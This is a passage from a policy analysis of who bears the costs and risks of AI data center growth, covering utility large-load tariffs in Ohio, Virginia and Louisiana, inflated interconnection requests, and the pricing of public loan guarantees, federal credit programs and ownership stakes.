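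Under the formula in AEP Ohio's *Data Center Tariff*, the minimum rises with site size, from about 60 percent of contracted capacity at 25 megawatts to 85 percent at about 117 megawatts. A company may raise its use gradually for up to four years and must then stay for eight more. Five years after the build-up ends, it can leave by paying three years of minimum charges. The contract has only three years left at that point, so leaving early saves the company nothing on those charges.

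These are strong terms for the wires, but AEP Ohio doesn't own power plants, so the terms can't protect anyone from higher generation prices. They also exempt data centers that already had service or a contract. New Project Media's *AEP Ohio touts ‘right-sized load’ as data center pipeline shrinks further* reports that the utility has signed agreements for nearly 18 gigawatts, of which 5.6 gigawatts came under the new tariff. That leaves about 12 gigawatts exempt, although AEP Ohio says a pending rate case could change this.

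### Requests that never become customers

A developer can ask several utilities for power and build wherever it can connect first. If three utilities each receive a request for the same 500-megawatt project, their forecasts together include 1,500 megawatts, though the project will use at most 500. Other requests come from speculators who have an option on land and hope to sell the site once it has a place in the queue. A utility can't easily tell these requests from serious ones when submitting a request costs almost nothing.

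Taken together, the announced plans for American data centers have become unrealistic. In *The Environmental Costs and Geography of U.S. Data Center Expansion*, Hernandez-Cortes, Meng and Weber (2026) calculated that if companies built every announced center on schedule, the industry would use 2,086 terawatt-hours of electricity in 2030. They call this an outer bound and cite a McKinsey forecast of 606 terawatt-hours.

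Requested capacity in Ohio fell as AEP Ohio required applicants to commit more money. Before the tariff, 50 customers had requested 30 gigawatts, about three times New York City's peak demand (Tomich, *Has Ohio found a way to predict the power needs*, 2026). The utility then required each applicant to control its site and pay $10,000 to $100,000 for an engineering study. Applicants paid for studies of projects totaling only about 13 gigawatts (The Marietta Times, *AEP Ohio says new data center tariff is working*, 2026). When the utility presented contracts with minimum charges and collateral, companies signed for 5.642 gigawatts.

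More than half of the requested capacity disappeared at a stage where the fee was trivial. A company that seriously intends to spend $2 billion won't withdraw because of a $100,000 fee, though some may have left because they expected the stricter terms. A plan based on the original queue would have been far too large. The drop doesn't show how many projects died, because some could have moved to another utility or decided to generate their own power. WOWO's *Data Center Energy Demand Dispute Heads to Ohio Supreme Court* reports that the system's peak demand has been between 8,000 and 10,500 megawatts, so even the signed agreements are large by comparison.

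Exaggerated requests can cost other customers money before anyone builds anything. PJM, which runs the grid and power market in all or part of 13 states, uses utilities' forecasts to decide how much generating capacity to buy, so a forecast that is too high raises the price for everyone. AEP (2025), AEP Ohio's parent company, told PJM that its Ohio projections included data centers that had requested and paid for a study. Manufacturers complain that the resulting 13-gigawatt forecast is at least 3.3 gigawatts too high, according to Energy Central's *Manufacturers say AEP Ohio still inflating data center demand after halving forecast*. Companies later signed commitments for less than half of the 13 gigawatts, which gives the complaint some support.

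Virginia's commission was stricter in a related decision. It found that Dominion had not shown all its planned data center spending was likely to happen in 2026 and 2027, so it based rates only on projects with signed service agreements or construction authorizations. Dominion can ask to include the rest in rates later if the customers arrive. An evaluator can apply the same test to any utility that cites growing demand to justify a new plant.

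### Dominion's terms for large customers

Virginia's new GS-5 class covers customers of at least 25 megawatts that use power steadily. The 14-year contract and collateral requirements apply only to agreements signed in January 2027 or later.

The minimum charge is lower for generation than for lines, which leaves 40 percent of the contracted generating capacity without a guaranteed payer. A company can also cut its contracted capacity by up to 20 percent at no cost if it gives three years' notice. A full 20 percent cut lowers its minimum payment to 48 percent of the original capacity for generation and 68 percent for lines. The company can drop another 30 percent if a different customer takes over that capacity.

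Dominion also buys capacity through PJM. The commission left that expense out of the minimum generation charge, so if a data center uses less power than planned, other customers could bear more of the cost of the capacity Dominion bought to serve it.

The commission did close one gap. Some large customers in Virginia can buy generation from a competing supplier, which could leave Dominion with plants it built for them. Most of these customers will now pay Dominion's minimum charge for generation even if they switch, except for some that had already left or given notice.

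Clean Virginia's *State Corporation Commission Approves Dominion Rate Hike, Punts on Data Center Costs* (2025) criticizes the commission for postponing the larger decision about how to divide the cost of power plants among customer classes. Dominion must present alternatives in its 2027 rate case. A minimum charge guarantees that a data center pays a certain share of its bill, but if the bill is too low, the minimum will be too low as well.

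### Entergy's plants for Meta

Entergy Louisiana asked to build three gas plants totaling 2,262 megawatts for Meta's data center in Richland Parish. Regulators approved the plants in August 2025 over objections from environmental, consumer and industrial groups (S&P Global, *Louisiana regulators approve new Entergy infrastructure for $10 bil Meta data center*, 2025).

The settlement, set out in Entergy Louisiana's *Joint Motion for Approval of Settlement Pursuant to Rule 57* (2025), gives other customers some real protections. Meta pays up front for the substations and lines that connect its site, so those costs never enter their rates. Entergy must obtain guarantees from the parent company and enforce them. If Meta leaves early, Entergy needs regulators' approval for how it uses the termination fee.

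But the settlement treats the three plants as resources for all of Entergy Louisiana's customers and entitles the company to a reasonable opportunity to recover what it prudently spends on them. The regulators did not approve the contract with Meta, and the public can't read it. If Meta's payments build up a surplus that later runs out, Entergy may ask to recover the resulting shortfall dollar for dollar. The cost of a 60-mile transmission line also goes into general rates, which Meta pays along with everyone else.

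The contract lasts 15 years, but the plants should run much longer. Entergy responds that its long-term plan already included four gas-fired units for 2041 to 2044, around the time the contract ends. If Meta left then, Entergy could use the plants built for Meta instead of adding those units, and other customers might lose little. The argument is sensible, but it depends on a demand forecast more than 15 years ahead. An evaluator should ask what customers would pay if Entergy didn't need the units until 2050.

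Construction costs add to the risk. *Entergy's Meta gas plant costs soar as utility seeks approval* (Hawkins, 2026) reports that one of the three plants is already over its original budget. Regulators can reject imprudent spending, but only the confidential contract would show whether Meta has to cover a legitimate overrun.

In March 2026, Meta agreed to seven more plants, bringing the total to ten plants and 7.5 gigawatts. Fortune (2026) reported that Meta will pay for all ten. *Entergy's data center-driven natural gas buildout will cost Louisiana residents* (2026), by IEEFA, a research group that favors a shift away from fossil fuels, argues that other customers remain liable if demand for AI falls short, and that the plants could raise gas prices and require new pipelines. Both claims can be true, because Meta can pay every charge in its contract without covering the plants' costs over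 their whole lives or their effect on the gas market.

A data center can affect other customers' bills even when it pays for its own plants. Entergy separately wants to buy Cottonwood, an existing gas plant in Texas, and originally planned to pay $1.8 billion for it (Walton (2026), in *Under pressure, Entergy looks to mitigate cost of $1.8B Texas gas plant*). Entergy Louisiana's chief executive, Phillip May, said that no single customer was driving the purchase and that a 2023 plan had already predicted a shortage from 2027. R. Lane Sisung, a consultant for the regulators' staff, agreed that Entergy would eventually need more power, but testified that the size and timing of Meta's demand mainly caused the near-term shortage.

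Meta has now agreed to contribute $331 million (Mckendry, 2026, *Meta agrees to cover $331 million in power costs under Entergy deal*). It would pay $238 million toward Westlake, another Entergy plant. The seller of Cottonwood would also cut the plant's price by $100 million and recover $93 million of that by charging more for equipment for Meta's second data center. Buying Cottonwood would add $3.60 a month to a typical household's bill in the first year, compared with $7.27 under the original proposal. Sisung expects the net cost to fall to 84 cents after Westlake opens, which Entergy plans for October 2030.

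The bargaining roughly halved the first-year cost to households but did not eliminate it. An evaluator should therefore ask the utility for complete plans with and without the data center, and compare what other customers pay under each. Checking only the plants officially attributed to the data center would have missed Cottonwood.

Regulators are due to vote on both Cottonwood and the seven new plants on December 16. Opponents have asked a court to stop the vote on the new plants, arguing that the commission adopted its fast-track process without telling the public (Hawkins, 2026, *Groups ask judge to halt Louisiana PSC vote*).

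### Whether data centers raise or lower other customers' bills

New demand can lower bills by spreading fixed costs over more sales. Suppose a utility has fixed costs of $900 million a year and sells 9 billion kilowatt-hours, so customers pay 10 cents per kilowatt-hour toward those costs. A data center then adds 3 billion kilowatt-hours a year. The average falls to 8.75 cents if the grid has spare capacity and serving the site adds $150 million a year, but rises to 11.25 cents if the utility needs new plants and lines costing $450 million a year. It stays at 10 cents if the added cost is $300 million. In the $450 million case, a tariff that charged the data center the full amount would keep everyone else at 10 cents.

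Evidence from the early 2020s mostly fits the favorable case. Researchers at Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory found in 2025 that states where electricity use had grown fastest since 2019 tended to have smaller price increases, after allowing for other causes. Their data ended in 2024, and they warned that the pattern might not continue as utilities ran out of spare capacity.

Entergy also claims that Meta's contributions to shared costs, including storm repairs, should save other customers about $650 million over 15 years, according to Louisiana Economic Development's *Entergy Louisiana breaks ground on new state of the art generation facilities*. Entergy (2026) announced in August that the first money from its data center agreements had begun to reduce bills. These claims come from the utility and the state agency that recruited Meta. An independent reviewer would subtract the cost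 of Cottonwood and any unpaid balance on the plants from the savings.

Evidence from power markets is less favorable. *Processing Power* (2026), a working paper from the Federal Reserve Bank of Dallas, used a model that chooses the cheapest available power plants for each hour. It estimates that existing data centers have raised average American wholesale power prices by 3 to 5 percent, and by much more near the main clusters. By 2028, prices could rise by 20 percent with a moderate buildout, or by 50 percent if companies build the data centers they have proposed and run them at high utilization. The 50 percent increase looks unlikely given Ohio's experience, where most of the proposed demand disappeared.

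A household's bill also includes charges for wires and other items that don't follow wholesale prices. If wholesale power makes up 40 percent of the bill, the increase so far would add 1.2 to 2 percent, and the moderate case would add 8 percent.

Capacity costs have risen much more sharply. PJM pays power plants to be available in future years, at a price set by auction. The total cost rose from $2.2 billion for the year starting in June 2024 to $14.7 billion for the next. PJM's independent market monitor attributed $9.3 billion of the later bill to data centers, including some not yet built. Utilities that own enough plants to meet their own needs are partly shielded, because they also receive the higher price. Customers of a utility that owns only wires, such as AEP Ohio, don't have this protection. *Taxing Artificial Intelligence* (Faivre and Cen, 2026) reports that typical residential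 bills there rose by about $27 a month in June 2025, partly because of data center demand.

In Virginia, a 2024 study for JLARC found that data centers were paying the full cost of serving them under current rates. But JLARC expected their growth to add $14 to $37 a month, before inflation, to a typical Dominion household's generation and transmission costs by 2040. The utility would have to build expensive new plants, and imported power would cost more.

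Dominion's figures for 2024 cast some doubt on the first finding. Customers in the new GS-5 class provided a 6.28 percent return on the assets that serve them, less than any other class except outdoor lighting. Other large customers provided 20.75 percent. If Dominion's debt cost 4 to 5 percent, its overall cost of capital was roughly 7 to 7.5 percent, so by this measure the largest users paid slightly less than their full cost. The result depends on the formula for dividing shared costs, which is why the 2027 rate case is important.

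These findings are compatible because a data center can lower other customers' bills when it uses spare capacity and raise them when it needs new supply. Much of the older evidence comes from a time when utilities had more spare capacity. For a large site proposed now, an evaluator should assume that it will raise other customers' costs unless the utility can show otherwise.

Customers of an electric cooperative face an additional risk because they own it, so there are no outside shareholders to absorb a loss. JLARC warned that a cooperative could go bankrupt if a data center left a large enough power bill unpaid.

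### Customers have paid for canceled power plants before

In 2008, South Carolina Electric & Gas and the state-owned utility Santee Cooper ordered two reactors for the V.C. Summer nuclear plant. A state law passed the year before let the private utility raise rates during construction and recover its prudent costs even if it abandoned the project. The owners abandoned the project in July 2017, after spending about $9 billion. By then, South Carolina Electric & Gas customers had paid about $2 billion toward the reactors. A later settlement left them to pay about $2.3 billion more over 20 years.

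The owners did have a guarantee from Toshiba, the parent of the reactor builder Westinghouse. After Westinghouse went bankrupt, Toshiba agreed to pay about $2.2 billion, which was only about a quarter of what the owners had spent. An evaluator should therefore check the maximum amount of a parent company's guarantee for a data center as well as the parent's credit rating.

The Washington Public Power Supply System, a group of public utilities, began building five reactors in the 1970s because planners expected electricity demand in the Northwest to keep growing rapidly. Demand grew more slowly, costs rose sharply, and the group finished only one. For two of the canceled reactors, 88 utilities had signed contracts to pay even if the plants never ran. In 1983, Washington's Supreme Court ruled that the state's public utilities had no legal authority to sign these contracts. The group then defaulted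 on $2.25 billion of bonds, and the bondholders took much of the loss. Customers in the region paid for the other two canceled reactors through valid contracts with the federal Bonneville Power Administration.

A gas plant that loses its data center is less of a problem than an unfinished reactor because it can still generate power for other customers, but the legal questions are the same. Before relying on a minimum charge or an exit fee, a regulator should confirm that the company signing the contract has the authority and the assets to pay, and find out what state law lets the utility collect from other customers if the company doesn't pay.

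### Company pledges and federal rules

Several large technology companies signed a Ratepayer Protection Pledge at the White House in March 2026, promising to pay for the power and grid upgrades their data centers need. Entergy calls its own version Fair Share Plus and promotes its expanded agreement with Meta as consistent with both.

A pledge is a useful starting point for negotiation, but it doesn't define a company's full cost. That cost might include only the charges in the company's contract, or also the balance left on a plant after the contract ends and the effect on market prices. Regulators can enforce a settlement that specifies an amount and the company that owes it, but households have no way to enforce a promise to pay their share of Cottonwood.

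Federal rules can settle only part of the question, because the Federal Energy Regulatory Commission oversees interstate transmission and wholesale markets, while states set retail rates. In October 2025, the US energy secretary asked the commission to consider rules under which large customers would pay the full cost of the transmission upgrades they need. Even if the commission adopted such rules, Louisiana would still decide who pays for Entergy's gas plants.

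Louisiana has tried to use its tax break to protect other electricity customers. Governor Jeff Landry announced a framework in October that requires companies seeking the state's data center sales tax exemption to submit written commitments in eight areas, including protection for existing electricity customers. Logan Atkinson Burke of the Alliance for Affordable Energy, a consumer group, told the reporter Mckendry that the framework gives the state's development agency leverage but no clear legal way to force a data center to comply.

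## Pricing public loans, guarantees and ownership stakes

A government can also guarantee the loans of a data center or of the power plant that supplies it. A government that guarantees enough loans will eventually have to repay some of them, so the cost of a guarantee is the average amount it should expect to pay. Guarantees are easy to present as free because the government pays nothing when it signs them.

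### The expected loss on a guarantee

For a default at a known date, the calculation is:

Expected loss = p × E × (1 − R)/(1 + r)^t

Here p is the probability of default, E is the exposure (the amount still owed at default), R is the share lenders recover by selling the assets, r is the discount rate and t is the number of years until default. A full estimate repeats the calculation for every year of the loan and adds the results.

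Suppose a state guarantees a $1 billion bank loan for the hypothetical $2 billion data center. The borrower has a 10 percent chance of defaulting in year five, when it would still owe $800 million. Selling the site would recover 60 percent of that debt. The expected loss is $32 million, or $26 million in present value at a 4 percent discount rate. If the borrower pays the state a $10 million fee at the start, the guarantee's net cost to the state is $16 million.

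If the borrower defaults, the state pays cash whether or not the guarantee attracted the project. The guarantee's cost therefore belongs with the road and the land discount in the earlier formula, and the but-for share doesn't reduce it. In the demand test, the project had an expected gain of $17 million at a but-for share of 60 percent. A free guarantee would turn that gain into a loss of $9 million.

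Suppose the state guarantees ten such loans. If the defaults are unrelated, the chance of five or more is about 1 in 600. But AI data centers depend on a small group of customers, so they could fail together. Suppose there is a 20 percent chance of an AI downturn, and each borrower has a 40 percent chance of default in a downturn and a 2.5 percent chance otherwise. Each loan still has a 10 percent chance of default overall, but the chance of five or more defaults rises to about 1 in 14.

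Recoveries would probably fall too, because the state would be selling several data centers when few companies wanted one. The last column assumes that lenders recover only 20 percent in a downturn.

| Ten guarantees | Unrelated defaults | Defaults cluster | Defaults cluster and recoveries fall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Expected cost, present value | $263 million | $263 million | $473 million |
| Average payout in a downturn, undiscounted | $320 million | $1.28 billion | $2.56 billion |
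| Chance that five or more default | 0.2 percent | 7 percent | 7 percent |

When defaults cluster, a very large bill becomes much more likely, but the average cost stays the same unless recoveries also fall. A state should therefore cap its total exposure to the industry as well as pricing each guarantee, especially if a fall in technology shares would cut its income tax revenue at the same time.

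### How the federal government calculates the cost

The Federal Credit Reform Act of 1990 requires agencies to budget for the lifetime cost of a loan or guarantee, excluding administrative costs, when they commit to it. This credit subsidy cost is the present value of what the government expects to pay out minus what it expects to receive. For a loan, the government pays out the money it lends and receives principal, interest, fees and anything it recovers after a default. For a guarantee, it pays lenders' claims and receives fees and recoveries.

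The Energy Department gives each borrower a credit rating and estimates its chance of default from the default rates of similarly rated companies, as the Government Accountability Office (GAO) explains in *DOE Loan Programs' Costs*. Ten years into a 25-year loan, a borrower rated BB+, just below investment grade, may have an 11 percent chance of default, and one rated CCC a 60 percent chance. The department revises its estimates every year. If the estimated cost rises, a permanent appropriation covers the increase without another vote in Congress.

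The main dispute is about the discount rate. The law requires agencies to use the interest rates on Treasury debt, which investors regard as almost free of default risk. Suppose the government lends $100 million for a year and, after defaults, expects to get back $104 million. At a Treasury rate of 4 percent, that repayment is worth $100 million today, so the loan appears to cost nothing. A private lender might want an expected return of 7 percent, because the losses would come mostly in recessions. At that rate the repayment is worth $97.2 million, so the loan costs $2.8 million.

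Economists call the second method fair value. Its supporters argue that the cost of federal credit should include market risk, which the official method excludes, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Federal Credit Programs*. Opponents answer that the government borrows at Treasury rates, so fair value adds a charge to the budget that no one pays in cash.

The choice of method can turn a saving into a cost. The Congressional Budget Office's *Estimates of the Cost of Federal Credit Programs in 2027* estimates that all federal loans and guarantees planned for that year would save $15.3 billion by the official method but cost $51.9 billion at fair value. Most of these loans are mortgages. For loans to businesses, the average subsidy is 0.1 percent of the amount lent by the official method and 8.4 percent at fair value.

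The gap is especially wide at the Energy Department. The administration wants to lend $70 billion in 2027 under section 1706, which finances energy infrastructure, and $6 billion under section 1703, which finances innovative technology. CBO puts the combined fair-value cost at $7.1 billion, or about 9 percent of the amount lent. The official cost of the section 1703 loans is $0.2 billion, and the section 1706 loans can add at most a few hundred million dollars to the official total.

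Both methods start with the same forecast of defaults, which for these programs comes from the administration that wants to make the loans. The estimated subsidy rate fell in both programs this year mainly because projected default rates fell. A reviewer should therefore ask what changed in the borrowers or their contracts to justify the lower default projections.

For a data center guarantee, fair value is a better guide than the official figure to whether the deal is worthwhile, because the losses would come mainly in a downturn and private guarantors charge for that risk. The official figure is still useful for predicting the effect on the budget.

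### The record of the Energy Department's loans

The program's two best-known borrowers are Solyndra and Tesla. Solyndra, a solar panel maker, failed in 2011 after receiving $528 million, Bloomberg reported. Tesla repaid its $465 million loan in 2013, nine years early, with around $20 million in interest, according to Fortune's *Obama's energy loan program is no boondoggle after all* (2013). Even if the government had borrowed the money at no cost, it would need the interest from about 26 loans like Tesla's to cover the amount Solyndra received.

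The portfolio as a whole did much better than Solyndra. By November 2014, five of 34 loans and guarantees had defaulted, at an estimated cost of $807 million, or 3.7 percent of the money paid out. The department's estimate of the portfolio's lifetime cost had fallen from about $4.5 billion to $2.2 billion. Most of that improvement came from one loan to a car company whose credit rating had risen sharply. The estimated cost of the other lending program, which guaranteed energy projects, had risen from $1.33 billion to $1.81 billion.

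GAO found that none of the 21 projects with a contract to sell their output had defaulted, while five of the nine without one had. Most of the contracts ran for 20 or 25 years. By this measure, a data center with a 20-year lease to a strong company resembles a solar farm, while one that has to keep finding customers is more like Solyndra's factory.

The latest totals look better still. By September 2025, the program had paid out $49.0 billion and had actual and estimated losses of $1.03 billion, or 2.1 percent, according to the Department of Energy's *LPO Portfolio Performance Summary*. But many of the loans are recent and could still go bad. The newest large borrowers are also regulated utilities, which seldom default because they can usually recover their costs from customers. A low loss rate on those loans is therefore partly due to customers bearing some of the risk.

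Interest payments from borrowers don't by themselves show that the program made a profit. In November 2014, Bloomberg reported that the government expected to earn $5 billion, while GAO put the portfolio's lifetime cost at $2.2 billion. The $5 billion figure probably excluded the Treasury's borrowing costs. The department's current figure of $6.2 billion in interest also excludes them, according to a footnote.

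Officials running a lending program should expect some loans to fail. If none do, the program is probably lending to companies that could have borrowed privately. Evaluators should judge a portfolio by whether its losses stay within the estimate Congress relied on, and a single failure by what officials knew and what terms they accepted. In early 2011, for example, the Energy Department allowed new private investors in Solyndra to be repaid ahead of taxpayers. Critics can reasonably object to that decision whether or not the rest of the portfolio did well.

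### Toll roads and the Channel Tunnel

The US Department of Transportation lends to toll roads through its TIFIA program and often lets borrowers postpone interest for years. It lent $140 million to the South Bay Expressway near San Diego, which opened in 2007 as the local housing market collapsed. The expressway went bankrupt in 2010. The department also lent $430 million to the company that built part of State Highway 130 in Texas. That section opened in 2012, and the company went bankrupt in 2016. Traffic on both roads was far below forecast, and the federal government came out of both bankruptcies as a part owner.

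TIFIA lets other lenders be repaid first in normal times, but the law gives the federal loan equal rank with theirs in a bankruptcy. Suppose a company goes bankrupt owing $900 million to banks and $300 million to the government, and its road is worth $800 million. The government would recover $200 million with equal rank, but nothing if it ranked behind the banks. CBO estimates that the TIFIA loans planned for 2027 will cost $0.2 billion by the official method and $1.2 billion at fair value.

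Britain and France tried to avoid public losses on the Channel Tunnel by ruling out government money and guarantees. Construction cost about 80 percent more than planned, and traffic was far below forecast. In 2007, the tunnel company Eurotunnel wrote off more than half its debt. Private lenders and shareholders bore most of the loss.

Even so, the public was not completely protected. The governments extended the company's right to run the tunnel from 55 years to 99, and the state-owned railways had promised the company minimum payments for the first 12 years. An evaluator should also price any similar promises made outside a data center's loan agreement, such as a city's contract to buy computing.

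### Which company owes the money

Data centers increasingly borrow through special-purpose companies, each set up only to own one project and borrow against it. If the project fails, lenders can claim its assets but usually not those of the technology company that uses it.

IEEE ComSoc's *AI is more than a bubble; it's a data center debt bomb*, quoting The Wall Street Journal, describes how Meta's Hyperion campus in Louisiana was financed. The investment firm Blue Owl put about $3 billion into a joint venture called Beignet Investor for an 80 percent stake. Meta kept the other 20 percent in return for the $1.3 billion it had already spent. Beignet then sold $27 billion of bonds that mature in 2049, and the debt appears in Beignet's accounts instead of Meta's.

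Meta rents the campus on leases with an initial term of four years, which it can extend. Bondholders wouldn't make loans maturing in 2049 with only a four-year lease as backing, so Meta also gave a residual-value guarantee for the first 16 years. Under this kind of guarantee, if the tenant leaves and the property is worth less than a set amount, the guarantor pays the difference, up to any cap in the contract. If the guaranteed value is $800 million and the site is worth $500 million, the difference is $300 million. A rent guarantee would instead cover the tenant's missed rent.

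The distinction matters at the campus planned for Pike County, Ohio. SB Energy, a subsidiary of the Japanese investment firm SoftBank, will own the site and lease it to OpenAI. Nvidia will support the financing and be the only chip supplier (Hess, 2026, *Nvidia swaps credit support for exclusive chip sales*). OpenAI needs this support because it has no investment-grade credit rating (Gardizy, Ramkumar and Driebusch, 2026, *Nvidia in Talks With OpenAI to Guarantee $250 Billion Financing*).

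In July, the companies were discussing a guarantee of about $250 billion for 10 gigawatts, but in August Nvidia agreed to at most $105 billion. OpenAI can take up to roughly 8 gigawatts, of which the first 800 megawatts should open by 2028 (Bloomberg, *Nvidia Will Back First Phase of OpenAI Project*, 2026). *Nvidia's $105bn Ohio guarantee covers buildings, not OpenAI* (Dina, 2026) reports that Nvidia is guaranteeing the value of the data centers, not OpenAI's rent.

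In November, Nvidia's interim chief executive, Colette Kress, said the company's data-center loan guarantee takes effect only once financing, land, power and computing purchases are under way (Technopolis News, *Nvidia spells out when its data-center loan guarantees apply*, 2026). If a local government built a road for a project that stalled before then, it could not count on Nvidia's money.

A guarantor can also weaken at the same time as the borrower. Nvidia earned $64.9 billion in its latest quarter, so it could now pay the full $105 billion from less than two quarters' profit. But the guarantee would probably come due during a slump in AI spending, when Nvidia's own sales would be falling.

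A public lender should therefore list every company in the deal and what each owes, to whom and up to what limit. It should also find out where its own loan ranks in the order of repayment and who owns the processors, since the tenant may own them or have pledged them to another lender. For example, a public loan for the Meta data center may actually be a loan to Beignet that ranks behind $27 billion of bonds.

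### The argument over a federal backstop

In November 2025, OpenAI's chief financial officer, Sarah Friar, told a Wall Street Journal conference that a government backstop "can really drop the cost of the financing." She withdrew the remark that night, saying the word "backstop" had muddied her point about government and industry building capacity together, according to Quartz's *OpenAI walks back remarks about government support for its AI spending spree*.

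The next day, chief executive Sam Altman wrote, "We do not have or want government guarantees for OpenAI data centers." Bloomberg's *Altman Says OpenAI Doesn’t Want a Government Bailout for AI* (2025) reports that he also opposed taxpayer bailouts of companies that make bad decisions. He did say OpenAI had discussed loan guarantees for American chip factories. David Sacks, then the White House's AI adviser, promised "no federal bailout for AI," according to Tom's Hardware's *Sam Altman distances OpenAI from data center bailout talk* (2025).

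Friar's original point was financially sound. A federal guarantee would let a developer borrow at a lower rate because taxpayers would take over some of the lenders' risk. The amount the developer saves is therefore a rough estimate of what the guarantee is worth. In Ohio, Nvidia took on that kind of risk in exchange for exclusive chip sales, so a government that gives the same protection for free is getting a worse deal than Nvidia did.

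Some critics believe a bailout has begun in other forms. Gyauch-Lewis and Scherer (2026), in *How Congress’s Permitting Bill Doubles as an AI Bailout*, use the law professor Cheryl Block's distinction between overt bailouts, such as cash and guarantees, and covert ones, such as looser rules. They classify a permitting bill that the Senate passed in November as covert, while acknowledging that it pledges no taxpayer money. This definition is broad enough to include almost any rule an industry likes. Their other example is more relevant to public risk because it deals with debt. In August, the Securities and Exchange Commission eased its requirements for some data center debt, which makes it easier to package and sell. If banks and pension funds come to hold a lot of that debt, a government will find it harder to let the borrowers fail.

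Pressure for public money is likely to grow. IEEE ComSoc cites a JPMorgan Chase estimate that the AI buildout will cost at least $5 trillion and leave a $1.4 trillion funding gap for private credit and governments to help fill.

### What governments have committed so far

The large federal loans have gone to power and grid companies, not to data centers. The next table separates loans that the Energy Department has closed from conditional commitments, which become loans only if the borrower meets further requirements.

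| Purpose | Amount | Status |
|---|---|---|
| Southern Company: power plants and grid in Georgia and Alabama | $26.5 billion | Closed |
| AEP Texas: about 100 transmission projects | Up to $3.26 billion | Closed in July 2026 |
| American Electric Power: lines in five other states | $1.6 billion | Closed |
| Constellation: restart of the Crane reactor in Pennsylvania | $1 billion | Closed |
| Early equipment orders for ten large reactors | $17.5 billion | Conditional |
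| Constellation: more output from 15 existing reactors | $5 billion | Conditional |

Most of these figures come from the Department of Energy's *Energy Dominance Financing Office Celebrates One Year* (2026). The Texas loan appears in the department's *Learn more about Loans*, and the last commitment is in Canary Media's *The DOE announces $5B loan to Constellation for nuclear uprates*.

Not all of this lending should count as support for AI. Crane has a direct connection because Microsoft has agreed to buy its power. The Texas loan's connection is less clear. Patteson (2026), in *Trump finalizes $3 billion loan to upgrade Texas grid*, links it to demand from data centers, while the department emphasizes lower bills and a stronger grid. An evaluator could assign data centers a share of each loan's subsidy cost in proportion to their use of the new equipment.

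Official totals also need careful reading. The Energy Department says it has "deployed" $30 billion to utilities, but three loan packages account for nearly all of that, so the figure seems to include money that borrowers have yet to draw. In January, the department also said it was canceling or revising $83.6 billion of loans and conditional financing from the previous administration (Tamborrino, 2026, *Energy Department touts $84B in cuts, changes to loan portfolio*).

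The federal government also helps by providing land. In July 2025, the Energy Department chose four of its sites, in Idaho, Tennessee, Kentucky and South Carolina, for private data centers and power plants. Gardizy and colleagues report that the government controls the power for OpenAI's campus in Ohio, that Japan is paying for that power under a trade deal, and that Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick has been helping to decide who gets it. The subsidy is the difference between the market value of this scarce power and what OpenAI pays for it.

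Municipal bonds can make public lending look far larger than it is. In September 2025, Doña Ana County, New Mexico, approved up to $165 billion of industrial revenue bonds for a data center called Project Jupiter. The county isn't lending that money and doesn't have to repay the bonds. It takes legal title to the property, which frees the company from property tax, and the company agreed to pay $360 million over 30 years instead. An evaluation should therefore count the waived tax as a concession and leave out the $165 billion. Bonds should be included if a city or public utility pledges its own revenue to repay them.

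Other governments rely more on direct spending and ownership:

- **European Union.** In February 2025, the European Commission announced a plan to mobilize €200 billion for AI, including €20 billion for very large computing sites. About €150 billion of the total was to come from companies. Its AI Factories program is more concrete, with the EU and member states sharing the cost of supercomputers that researchers and companies can use.
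- **Britain.** The government paid £225 million for Isambard-AI, a supercomputer in Bristol that opened in 2025, and promised up to £750 million for another in Edinburgh. Its AI Growth Zones mainly offer private developers quicker planning and grid connections.
- **India.** A five-year program approved in 2024 has a budget of about $1.25 billion. It pays up to 40 percent of the cost of computing for eligible users.
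- **The Gulf.** Saudi Arabia's sovereign wealth fund owns the AI company Humain. In the United Arab Emirates, the state-backed company G42 is building a one-gigawatt site for OpenAI within a planned five-gigawatt campus.

Britain's supercomputer in Bristol exists, but most of the €200 billion that the European Commission announced was, at the time, money it hoped others would provide. An evaluator comparing countries should use what governments have signed or spent, and record announcements separately.

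### Lending, owning shares or owning the computers

A lender can lose nearly everything but gets back at most its principal and interest, however well the company does. A shareholder also gains if the company succeeds. Warrants are a compromise that gives the government the right to buy shares later at a fixed price, which is valuable only if the company prospers.

Suppose a government puts $100 million into a data center company in one of these forms. The table uses invented odds to show the government's gain or loss in present value, in millions of dollars.

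| Outcome | Probability | Guarantee | Loan | Loan with warrants | Shares |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Boom | 25% | 0 | 0 | +40 | +160 |
| Ordinary | 50% | 0 | 0 | 0 | −10 |
| Bust | 25% | −60 | −60 | −60 | −100 |
| Average | | −15 | −15 | −5 | +10 |

The guarantee and the loan cost the same, although only the loan requires cash at the start. Shares have the best average result in this example but lose the most in a bust, which is why investors expect a higher return from them. The $10 million is therefore payment for taking a risk rather than free money.

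The Energy Department negotiated a share of Tesla's gains but lost it through one clause. It held warrants to buy about 3 million Tesla shares at roughly $7.50 each, which would lapse if the company repaid its loan early. Tesla did so when its shares were trading at around $90. At that price, the warrants would have been worth about $250 million, nearly half of what Solyndra received.

The case for sharing gains is strongest when companies are young and risky, because interest from those that repay their loans can't by itself cover the losses on those that fail. The government set a precedent in the chip industry in August 2025, when it took about 10 percent of Intel in exchange for $8.9 billion, mostly grants that it had already awarded but not yet paid.

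Ownership stakes create other problems. President Trump has shown interest in government stakes in AI companies. Kyrylenko (2026), in *AI Bubble Fears Spark Bailout Debate As Trump Eyes Government Stakes*, objects that these would concentrate more power in Washington. That worry is reasonable even for people who favor public investment, because a government that owns part of one AI company may hesitate to regulate it, or may favor it when allocating electricity and land. Nonvoting shares or warrants held by an independent fund would reduce this conflict of interest but not remove it.

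A fee may be simpler than an ownership stake for an established borrower. Under section 1703, the Energy Department must generally charge borrowers for the expected cost of their loans. If the fee reflects fair value, taxpayers are paid for the risk in advance and don't need to become shareholders. A high fee might drive away the safest borrowers and leave the government with the riskiest, but the safest borrowers can get private loans and probably don't need public credit.

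Publicly owned computing makes most sense when the government wants the computing itself, such as for university research or confidential public work. The government then controls who gets access and doesn't have to rely on a private owner to pass on a subsidy. But it also has to replace the processors at every refresh cycle, so it must keep spending after the initial grant for a supercomputer.

### Whether compute subsidies reach users

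Some governments subsidize the use of computing rather than the construction of data centers. Beijing's city government commits 100 million yuan a year to companies working on large AI models, and Shanghai, Shenzhen and Chengdu have similar programs, according to *The Economics of AI Supply Chain Regulation* (Qian, Mehra and Liu, 2025). Two recent theoretical papers suggest that sellers may keep much of such a subsidy.

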